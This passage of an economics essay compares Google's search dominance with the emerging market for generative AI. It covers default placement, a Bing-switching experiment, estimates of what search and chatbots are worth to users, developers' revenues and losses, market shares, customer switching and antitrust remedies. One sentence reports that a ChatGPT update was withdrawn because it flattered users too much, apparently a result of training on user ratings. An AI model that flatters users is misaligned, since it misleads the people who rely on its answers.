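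The advantage that received the most attention at the trial was *default placement*, which means being the service a phone or browser uses unless its owner changes the setting. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others $26.3 billion for this in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Apple received the largest share, about $20 billion in 2022. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, but ruled that these contracts had unlawfully shut out rivals. In 2025 he banned exclusive contracts but let Google continue to pay for placement.

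Even if most users prefer Google, being the default can justify large payments if a modest fraction of people would otherwise use something else. As the leader, Google can also afford to pay more than its rivals. Evidence at the trial showed that Google gave Apple 36 percent of its revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. A rival that earned half as much per search would have to give up 72 percent to match this, and more if some users switched back to Google. Apple's head of services, Eddy Cue, testified that no price Microsoft could have offered would have persuaded Apple to choose Bing.

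### Paying people to use Bing

It is hard to tell from market shares alone why people use Google. Nearly 99 percent of people who use Google's Chrome browser search with Google, compared with about 22 percent of those who use Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default. This gap could mean that defaults strongly affect which search engine people use, or that people who like Google install Chrome.

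Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to find out. In the spring of 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, of whom 96 percent used Google. The researchers divided the Google users at random into several groups:

- A control group only learned how to change their bookmarks.
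- An "active choice" group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it.
- A "switch bonus" group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to make the same active choice.
- A "default change" group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.

The extension kept recording for two months. These are Bing's shares of the searches, including those by people who turned down the money (the switch bonus row combines all three payments):

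| Group | While the payment lasted | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | about 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | 73% | 40% |

Requiring Google users to choose a search engine made almost no difference to which one they used. If they had been staying with Google only because changing the setting was a nuisance, many more would have switched, so most of them wanted Google or thought they did.

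Trying Bing for two weeks led many people to keep using it. The switch bonus group faced the same choice as the active choice group, but Bing's share was about 20 percentage points higher at the end. Of those later asked why they had stayed, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. People could give both answers, so the experiment can't neatly separate quality from habit. On average, people who accepted $10 to switch still rated Google higher after trying Bing, but the gap had shrunk by about a third.

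The default change group shows the effect of inattention. Its members had used Bing for only two days, yet Bing's final share was 18 points higher among them than in the switch bonus group. The most obvious difference between the groups is that nobody had asked the default change group to choose again. Of those who kept Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38 percent said they wanted to keep it. In the researchers' model, about a third of users never reconsider their search engine.

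The researchers also made Bing worse for half of the people in the $10 group by having the extension secretly reverse the order of the ordinary results on every page. People noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share afterwards fell by only 3.4 points. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, though the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. According to the 2024 ruling, Google's internal experiments similarly suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

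People varied greatly in how strongly they preferred Google. Among those offered $1 to use Bing for two weeks, Bing got 31 percent of searches, and among those offered $25, it got 74 percent. In the researchers' model, the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or about $83 a year. In the survey that Russell cites, the price of giving up search engines altogether was at least $17,500 a year.

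These two numbers come from very different studies, and the experiment's participants were survey takers who may be unusually willing to change their habits for a few dollars. Still, one number is about 200 times the other. People care a lot about having a search engine, but most care little about having the best one. Yet Google has 89 percent of the American desktop market it shares with Bing. So a developer could win nearly all the customers with a product that most of them think is only slightly better.

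The researchers used their model to estimate what would happen to that 89 percent if the market worked differently:

| Change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users have to choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| Everyone pays attention, can switch freely and knows how good both are | 75.8% |
| Bing is everyone's default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% |
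| Bing is everyone's default permanently | 50.1% |

The last policy would make users worse off by about $73 each per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get around to switching back.

The experiment covered only desktop and laptop computers, and people may be less likely to change defaults on phones. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, another has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft provided the Bing data. But the results don't fully support either company's case. Google would still have about three-quarters of this market if everyone knew what they were choosing, which supports its claim that people prefer it. The remaining 13 points of its share come from people who have never properly tried Bing or never think about their settings.

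### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft could afford to compete with Google for longer than anyone else. In 2009 it launched Bing to replace its earlier search engines and agreed to provide Yahoo's search results. According to evidence at the trial, it has invested nearly $100 billion in search over about two decades. Despite this investment, it had about 6 percent of American searches in 2020.

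Google earns far more from search than Microsoft does, but Microsoft's share is still worth having. Microsoft's advertising revenue from search and news was more than $12 billion in the year to June 2024. Google's search revenue for 2024 was $198 billion, about sixteen times as much.

Microsoft's main difficulty was that its weaknesses reinforced one another. With fewer users, it had fewer ad clicks to sell and less money to offer for default placement. Without default placement, most people never found out that Bing was better than they thought. Improving the results did little to help, because people who never opened Bing didn't notice. For the same reason, sharing Google's data has little effect in the researchers' model.

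### Being first, being best and being the default

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $225 billion in search revenue for 2025, over 13 percent more than the year before, even though many people had started asking AI assistants their questions instead. Search revenue in the final quarter was $63 billion, roughly ten times Google's total revenue for 2005.

Being first had very little to do with Google's success. AltaVista and Lycos offered search years before Google, and GoTo sold ads by auction years before Google did.

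Search quality mattered much more than default placement, at least at the beginning. By 2009 Google had 80 percent of American searches, although Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser, normally came set to Microsoft's own search engine. Millions of people must have made the effort to use Google. Google was already paying for placement elsewhere, which helped, but the defaults alone would have favored Microsoft on most computers.

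Control of distribution better explains why nobody has caught up since, though its effect is hard to separate from that of quality. The 76 percent that Google would keep among attentive, well-informed users reflects how good the two search engines were in 2024, after Google had spent two decades reinvesting the income from its lead. The experiment could not measure how good Bing would have become if it had been the default on half the world's phones since 2010.

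If AI follows the same pattern, a developer gains a great deal by having the best product while people are still choosing which one to use, but little by releasing the first. This is because once people have chosen, even a rival with $100 billion to spend may not be able to win them over. In search, the period of choosing lasted about a decade, long enough for a company that started four years late to win.

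## How much of the value developers can keep

Nobody can yet measure what fraction of the value the developers of general-purpose AI would keep. But economists have estimated the fraction for past inventions, and enough is known about search and today's AI to make a rough comparison.

### What past innovators kept

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, made the best-known estimate of how much value innovators keep in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits a firm makes by innovating, beyond an ordinary return on its capital.

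Company accounts don't separate this extra profit from a firm's other earnings, so Nordhaus inferred it from prices and productivity. If a better process cuts the cost of making a lamp from $10 to $9 and the price also falls by $1, customers get the whole saving. If the price falls by only 93 cents, the manufacturer keeps 7 cents. So if productivity rises across the economy and prices fall by less than the resulting savings, firms must be keeping the difference.

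Using figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the savings from their innovations. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up, while everyone else went on benefiting. Over an innovation's whole life, innovators kept about 2.2 percent of its value.

A simplified calculation shows how 7 percent turns into 2.2. If an innovation saves the same amount every year forever, the innovator's share of the net present value is

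a × r / (r + d)

where a is the share it keeps at first, r is the discount rate and d is the rate at which its extra profit shrinks. A discount rate of 9 percent gives

0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) = 0.022

At Russell's rate of 5 percent, the answer would be 1.4 percent.

AI could differ from the average innovation in both the share of the saving that the developer keeps at first (a) and the rate at which its advantage fades (d). An AI system that does a lawyer's work might at first sell for a large part of the lawyer's fee, so its developer could start with far more than 7 percent of the saving. But developers have often matched each other's models within months, so that advantage could fade quickly. A developer that started with half of the saving and lost half of its remaining advantage every year would keep 7.6 percent of the value, more than three times Nordhaus's average.

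Software companies can also do much better than average because copies cost so little that a firm with the best program can supply the whole market before anyone catches up. But Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is the share of all producers together, and AI developers would have to split it with chipmakers, data center owners and any businesses that find clever ways to use the models.

Even a small share of Russell's figure is a lot of money. He imagined an extra $674 trillion of output a year, and 2.2 percent of that is almost $15 trillion. This table applies different shares to his figure and to two of the more cautious estimates:

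| Yearly gain from AI | Developers keep 0.1% | 2.2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's comfortable world: $674 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $14.8 trillion | $67 trillion |
| Economists' rapid scenario, United States in 2050: $11 trillion | $11 billion | $242 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Acemoglu's estimate, applied to the world: $0.8 trillion | $0.8 billion | $18 billion | $80 billion |

These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Nordhaus's 2.2 percent covers the whole life of an innovation, so a developer would get a larger share in the early years and a smaller one later.

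### What search is worth

The $17,500 a year that Russell quotes for search comes from a working paper later published as Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*. The researchers asked a representative sample of American internet users whether they would give up all search engines for a year in return for a given sum. They asked each person about only one sum, which varied from person to person, and estimated the sum that half of the people would accept.

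For search engines, this median was $14,760 in 2016 and $17,530 in 2017, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about $13,900 to $22,100 for the 2017 figure. Email was second at $8,414, followed by online maps at $3,648. The figure for all social media combined was $322.

Nobody in this survey had to give anything up. In a separate experiment about Facebook, the researchers carried out the choices of one in every 200 participants, who received the money only after staying off the site for a month. The median Facebook user wanted $37.76 for the month in 2017, or $453 over a year, which is more than people in the survey wanted for giving up all social media. Everyone in the experiment used Facebook, which explains some of the difference, but the exact numbers still deserve some caution.

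Another way to value search is to measure the time it saves. For *A Day without a Search Engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2010) took a random sample of queries that Americans had typed into a major search engine. They dropped those that made sense only online, such as searches for a particular website, and turned the rest into questions. Half of their 244 participants looked for answers, either on the web or in a University of Michigan library without internet access, while the other half observed. The searchers earned more for better answers.

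Participants answered 99.7 percent of the questions on the web and 90.2 percent in the library. Where both groups found an answer, it took an average of 7 minutes online and 22 minutes in the library. The published version, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013), added questions that people had sent to an online reference service, and the gap was smaller, with averages of 9 minutes online and 19 in the library. Raters found the library's sources more trustworthy, but web searchers got more of the factual questions right (66 percent against 43 percent). Google paid for part of the research.

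If a person has one such question a day and values their time at $20 an hour, saving 15 minutes on each question is worth $5 a day, or about $1,800 a year. The survey's figure is almost ten times as large.

The two studies measured different losses. In the time study, people without a search engine still had a good library and a librarian. The survey offered its respondents no replacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the survey's values are high partly for that reason, and partly because many people need search for their jobs. An accountant who went without search for a year while her colleagues kept it might well lose more than $17,530. But some of that loss would come from falling behind her colleagues, which wouldn't happen if nobody had search.

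The $1,800 figure isn't reliable either. Few people would spend 22 minutes in a library to find out how old an actor is, so counting every question as 15 minutes saved exaggerates the benefit. But the calculation also leaves out questions that the library couldn't answer and searches people make to reach a website.

Google collects much less than either amount. Alphabet gets a little under half of its revenue from the United States. If that also holds for search, about $400 per American adult came from the United States in 2025, out of $225 billion in search revenue worldwide. Alphabet doesn't publish the profit from search alone, but the division that includes search, YouTube and Android kept about 40 percent of its revenue as operating profit in 2024. At that rate, Google's annual profit from search is about $160 per American adult. This is roughly 1 percent of the survey's value and 9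 percent of the value of the time saved. Nordhaus's average falls between these percentages.

Google could hardly have earned this much by charging its users. The median user in the Bing experiment would have switched for about $83 a year, so Google would probably have lost a large part of its audience if it had charged more than that while Bing stayed free. Advertisers pay several times as much because they want to reach those users, whether or not the users care which search engine they use. AI developers get most of their money by selling the product directly to customers, who can compare prices.

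### What chatbots are worth

Several of the same researchers have since applied their method to AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for a month in return for a payment. They offered each person a single amount between $1 and $500. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

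To estimate how many people would accept each offer, they fitted the curve

share accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

where p is the offer in dollars, and α and β are numbers chosen to match the answers. The median is the offer at which the share is one half. To get the mean, they added up the share of people who would refuse at every price from zero to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve months gives the total consumer surplus. For March 2026 this was

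$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

up from $116 billion in July 2025. A third survey in July 2026 raised the total to $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. All of the increase since March came from having more users, as the value per user fell slightly.

The median in March was $11.48 a month, less than a tenth of the $124.50 mean. A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. About 12 percent of people refused even $500. The method counts each of them as wanting exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the mean. If many of them would have wanted thousands, the true total is much higher.

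The median chatbot user would want $11.48 to give up chatbots for a month, or about $138 a year, compared with $17,530 a year for search. This doesn't show that search is more than a hundred times as useful, because someone who gives up chatbots can still use a search engine, which may well answer with AI, while someone who gives up search engines in the other survey has nothing similar left. People may also want more than twelve times as much to give something up for a year as for a month, because a month is easier to plan around.

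The survey found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued having AI tools. Using several tools didn't make a significant difference either. The researchers take this as a hint that the average user could easily replace one tool with another. If so, most people may care little which chatbot they use, as with search engines.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion surplus with worldwide consumer spending on these tools, which they put at $14.2 billion for 2025. That spending equals about 8 percent of the surplus, even though it includes spending outside the United States. Collis reached a similar result for 2024 in a set of slides, with $97 billion of surplus and about $7 billion of American revenue, so users got around 93 percent of the gains. The other 7 percent was revenue rather than profit, and a developer that spends more than it takes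 in keeps none of it for now.

The bigger problem is that these comparisons cover only part of the business. Much of the money now comes from companies, and although about half of the people in the March survey used AI for work, they reported what it was worth to them, not to their employers.

### What developers earn

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before a planned public share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion from July to September, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most of this came from charges for tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

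Operating costs were $17.5 billion, so Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power under its long contracts. The costs also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and the cost of shares given to staff, Anthropic's profit margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

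The headline losses are far bigger, but they are misleading because most of the total comes from an accounting adjustment. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The adjustment made up $94 billion of that loss. Anthropic's lenders hold notes that they can exchange for shares. These notes became more valuable when the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

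OpenAI's 2025 accounts look much worse. The journalist Ed Zitron reported the audited figures, which the Financial Times verified and the newsletter capefearadvisors summarizes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, which was more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

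These losses don't show how much value developers will eventually keep. Much of their spending goes on training future models, and a company can lose money for years while building something very profitable. But a developer that has to keep training more expensive models to retain its customers may never become profitable.

This table compares search with generative AI. The total value of search is very rough, because it comes from multiplying each of the two values per person by 270 million American adults.

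| | Search | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the median American user | $17,530 a year (2017 survey) | about $138 a year (March 2026) |
| Value to all American users | $0.5 trillion a year (time saved) to $4.7 trillion (survey) | $183 billion a year (July 2026) |
| Worldwide revenue | Google: $225 billion (2025) | OpenAI: $13 billion (2025); Anthropic: $33 billion (January to September 2026) |
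| Operating profit | Google: perhaps $90 billion (2025) | OpenAI: a loss of $21 billion (2025); Anthropic: a loss of $0.6 billion (July to September 2026) |

Search is still ahead by every measure in the table. But Anthropic, which is five years old, had nearly three times as much revenue in a single quarter as Google had in all of 2005, when Google was seven. Google was already making a healthy profit by then, though.

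AI developers could overtake Google with a small share of the market they describe to investors. If that market is worth $30 trillion a year, 0.75 percent of it would equal Google's search revenue. Matching Google's profit would take about 2 percent, because at Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15 percent, a developer would need about $600 billion in revenue to make $90 billion.

### Whether competition will give the gains away

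Like Dubach, Graylin expects competition to pass most of the gains to the businesses that use AI, and then to their customers. He helped write a study of 51 successful AI projects, which found that the same technology produced very different results depending on how each company organized its work. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI worked independently and referred only difficult cases to people, and 30 percent where people had to approve its work. He concludes that this gain goes to the company using AI, not to the developer.

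The study shows that customers contribute a lot of the value themselves, which gives them a fair claim to keep it. But a productivity figure doesn't measure how customers and developers divide the gain. If AI makes a team 71 percent more productive, the developer could be charging the company a hundredth of the benefit or half of it.

The falling price of AI is better evidence for Graylin's view. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how much AI the United States produces, counting a more capable model as more output. They estimate that spending on computing for AI grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while output measured this way grew by over 2,000 percent a year. Spending was therefore about 2.4 times as large each year and output about 21 times as large, so a dollar bought almost nine times as much AI as it had a year earlier. A developer whose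 models improve that quickly can keep very little of the value of the improvement unless customers also buy far more.

So far, growth in use has made up for falling prices. In the third quarter, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, but extra use added roughly ten times as much. Graylin doubts that this can continue. He argues that people have only so much attention, and that demand for AI will eventually level off, as energy use per person did in rich countries. Developers would then face rising training costs and falling prices without the sales growth that now makes up for them.

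He compares them to Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet and briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Cisco was right about the internet, and its sales kept growing, but its shares lost more than 85 percent of their value and took until December 2025 to recover. This is a good warning to anyone buying shares in an AI company, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the value suppliers can keep, because Cisco went on making money and its shareholders lost because they had paid too much.

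Anthropic's revenue is the most obvious objection to Graylin's argument. He tries to explain its growth by pointing to a rush to try AI agents, customers who for now have no close substitute, and people who left OpenAI in protest at its deal with the Pentagon. He also points out that some of the industry's money is circular, because cloud companies invest in developers that then rent their computers. Gains on such investments made up nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in early 2026, but that is mainly a reason to be suspicious of the cloud companies' profits. The rush has also lasted longer than his essay suggests it should. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $44 billion a year when he wrote, and its third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but at 47 percent a quarter, revenue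 would still more than quadruple in a year.

A shortage of computing power helps explain why competition hasn't pushed prices down further. A rival can't take a developer's customers by charging less if it has no spare chips to serve them. Customers instead bid against each other for the available computing power, much as advertisers bid for a place on Google's results page. But the developers don't own most of the chips, and the owners can also raise their prices when computing power is scarce. Those higher prices pushed Anthropic back into an operating loss.

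Anthropic is trying to fix this by building its own data centers and signing long contracts. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. These commitments will look cheap if the shortage lasts, but if it ends soon, Anthropic may have to keep paying high prices for a lot of capacity after market prices have fallen.

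The strongest reason to think developers can keep charging is that many customers want the best model even when another is much cheaper. Suppose the best model costs $20 per programming task and succeeds 95 percent of the time, while a cheap one costs $1 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If each failure costs the customer $200 of an engineer's time, the average cost per task is $30 with the best model and $41 with the cheap one, so the best model is the better deal even at 20 times the price. By Graylin's figures, one of Anthropic's leading models cost about 28 times as much per token as a Chinese competitor in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's sales kept growing.

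But if the cheap model improves to 90 percent, it costs only $21 a task, and the best model would have to cut its price to below $11 to compete. The price a developer can charge therefore depends on how far ahead its model is and how much a mistake costs. Most people will be happy with the cheapest model for summarizing an email, but as models improve, they may take on work where mistakes are more expensive, which would help the leading developer.

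Graylin could be right that competition will prevent developers from keeping most of the gains, but wrong that there is no fortune to race for. The innovators Nordhaus studied kept only a little over 2 percent of the gains from their innovations. To match Google's search revenue, AI developers together would need to keep one part in 3,000 of the value Russell imagines, or about 2 percent of the gain to the American economy in the economists' rapid scenario. If Acemoglu is right, they would need to keep about 28 percent of the gain to the world.

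## Whether one firm will dominate AI as Google dominated search

Leading in AI is worth little extra if developers share the earnings evenly, however large the total. In search, Google ended up with about 90 percent of the market. No AI developer has a position like that at the end of 2026, and which one is ahead depends on whether you count consumers or businesses.

### Who is ahead

ChatGPT made OpenAI the clear leader among consumers in late 2022. *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached a billion users by June 2026. But its share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87 percent in January 2025 to about 65 percent a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from about 6 percent to 22 percent, according to Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. These figures leave out phone apps and the AI answers on Google's search page,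 so they probably understate Google's reach.

Among businesses, the lead has changed hands. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a paper about companies that buy from several AI developers, gives these shares of business spending on language models:

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

The numbers match those published by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, but other data support the same conclusion. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, can see which AI developers its American customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4 percent of them paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had been ahead. A year earlier, about 8 percent paid Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business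 AI adoption*. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) describes a slight recovery by OpenAI over the summer. By August, though, Anthropic's share was 43.8 percent and its lead was growing again, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

Ramp counts customers rather than spending, and a business that pays both companies counts as a customer of each. Google includes Gemini in its office software, so Ramp's count also misses many people who use Gemini at work, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*.

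### The cost of staying in

A large search engine can spread the cost of its index over more searches than a small one can. AI developers have a similar cost in training, which comes to hundreds of millions of dollars for one leading model. The researcher Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate it would grow about eightyfold in five years.

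This already seems to discourage new competitors. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The number of companies selling closed models, which customers can use but not download, stayed at ten from April to December 2025. Over the same year, the total number of companies offering models nearly doubled, almost entirely because of newcomers with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

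A developer also has to keep paying for new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that a model loses 96 percent of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within a year. The know-how a developer carries into its next model loses value more slowly, at 40 to 50 percent a year.

High fixed costs limit how many companies can compete, but they don't determine which one wins or guarantee that only one will. If staying at the frontier costs each firm $20 billion a year, and customers together pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, the market can support five equal firms. Size also helps less than in search, because each AI request uses a noticeable amount of computing power no matter how many customers the developer has. Several companies can still raise the money to compete. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines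 to watch* warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

### Whether users improve the product

A search engine can move a page up its results as soon as enough people click on it. Most AI models don't learn this way, because their parameters stay fixed after release. The developer can only use data from a model's users to help train the next model.

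Usage data can help a company improve its AI. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in September 2025 that it had used records of which code suggestions programmers accepted to retrain the model that makes them. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 percent more often. But users' approval can be misleading. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered people too much, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

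Competitors caught up with OpenAI even though it had far more users than anyone else for years, which suggests that usage data is not decisive. Demirer and colleagues show that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led a standard set of tests for about a year, but from April 2024 Anthropic and Google each led at times. In August 2025 xAI, which had far fewer users, released a fast, cheap programming model that quickly took customers from Anthropic and Google on OpenRouter.

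This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI's data may have helped it while its rivals did better for other reasons. Usage data could also matter more as AI does longer tasks. A conversation about a poem gives little indication of how good the answer was, but when an AI agent writes a program, the developer can often tell whether it worked. In search, ten times as much data produced only a small improvement, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI.

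### How easily customers leave

Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, can switch models by editing one piece of text. Zhang and colleagues used its records from 2024 to 2026 to measure how quickly customers switch. They tracked 62 models that ranked in the top tenth for ability at launch, starting four weeks later to give customers time to adopt them. The typical model lost half of its revenue share over the next 12 weeks and three quarters over 20. About four fifths of the lost share went to competitors' newer models, and most of the rest went to newer models from the same developer.

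Models' revenue fell more slowly than their share. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, so the median top model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but it loses customers to better ones.

Demirer and colleagues studied the 20 days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The new model took its customers almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues followed each model for a year, which could explain why their results look different. Customers may move to a developer's new model at once but take longer to change developers. Over the whole of 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point, and none of the ten most popular models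 in December had existed in February.

Users' loyalty to a model also varies with the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a top model loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, but keeps its share of translation. Demirer and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, to measure how concentrated each kind of work was. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, while translation scored nearly 8,000, about as concentrated as American search. The market as a whole was less concentrated than the individual kinds of work because different developers lead in different kinds.

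In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) concluded that such differences give developers a chance to keep customers and hold their prices up. That looks right for translation but much too optimistic for programming, which makes up about half of OpenRouter's use.

But OpenRouter's customers use it because they want to be able to switch, and larger companies behave differently. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11 percent of business teams changed developers in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a developer they already used. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. About half of the companies there used more than one model in a month by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those still gave over 90 percent of their work to a single model. Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's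 models, so the records would overstate the loyalty of a company that also used Claude elsewhere.

Kharazian finds in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of Ramp's customers paid both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year earlier. He suggests that either different teams prefer different tools, or companies are trying out a second supplier before choosing one. If they are still trying out suppliers, the share paying both will shrink as they choose.

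OpenAI could lose its lead, even though so few business customers leave, because the market is growing quickly. Businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025, according to an estimate that Demirer and colleagues cite. Most of the spending in a market growing that fast is new, so a developer can fall behind without losing any customers.

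Slow market growth could likewise protect the next leader. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp's customers spent only 1.65 percent more on AI in October 2026 than in September. Anthropic's total sales grew much faster over the summer, so Ramp's customers may not be typical. But once growth slows, a developer will have to win existing customers away from the leader, and so far customers have seldom switched.

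### Phones, browsers and office software

ChatGPT won most of its users without being the default on anyone's phone. Other developers have better access to customers. Google controls Android and Chrome, and can put Gemini's answers above its search results. Microsoft can add AI to the office software that companies already have. Okta, which makes software that employees use to log in to other programs, found that Anthropic had more business accounts than any other specialist AI company in March 2026. But it had fewer than half as many accounts as Microsoft 365, and under a tenth as many monthly users. Many people use Microsoft 365 only to write documents, so these figures show how many customers Microsoft could offer AI to rather than how successful its AI has been.

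Apple's deals with Google suggest that defaults have so far worked differently for AI than for search. Google pays Apple around $20 billion a year for default placement in search. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Google's models would power a new version of Siri, Apple's assistant. Apple was reportedly going to pay Google about $1 billion a year for this, because it already had the customers and needed a good model. If several models become good enough, Apple could charge AI developers for that position.

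Being the default helped Google partly because many people had never properly tried Bing. A rival would find it harder to displace ChatGPT by becoming the default, because a billion people have already tried ChatGPT. An assistant that remembers past conversations also gives its users a reason to stay that search engines never offered. Familiarity and memory both make it harder for a new assistant to find an audience.

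### The 2025 remedies ruling

In September 2025 Judge Mehta decided what Google would have to do about its illegal search monopoly. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for default placement. He refused, partly because he thought ending the payments would hurt Apple, Mozilla and others that rely on them. He also cited AI companies, which he wrote were already better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

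He did not want Google to repeat its search strategy with AI, though, so he applied the new rules to Gemini as well. Google may pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't forbid the phone maker to install ChatGPT too. It can't require Gemini as a condition of access to its app store, or make payments depend on keeping Gemini for more than a year. Google also has to share part of its search index and some data about users' behavior with qualified competitors.

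Sandeep Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), he complains that the courts found Google had broken the law and then left it with its "competitive weapons". The Bing experiment partly supports this complaint, since people rarely reconsider a default. But the ban on exclusive deals lets a phone maker offer several assistants, which may be enough to preserve competition while people are still trying them.

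Both sides have appealed, so the rules could still become stricter or looser. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that sued alongside it argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with money from its illegal conduct, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that it won by having a better product. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

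### Cheap models that follow the leader

Anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model, which nobody could do with Google's search engine. By December 2025, 14 such models on OpenRouter each had at least ten companies competing to host them. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years.

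Followers can also learn from the leader's product through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to train smaller open-weight models. One of these beat OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, on a difficult mathematics test. A follower with access to a closed model can collect its answers in the same way, even if the developer forbids it.

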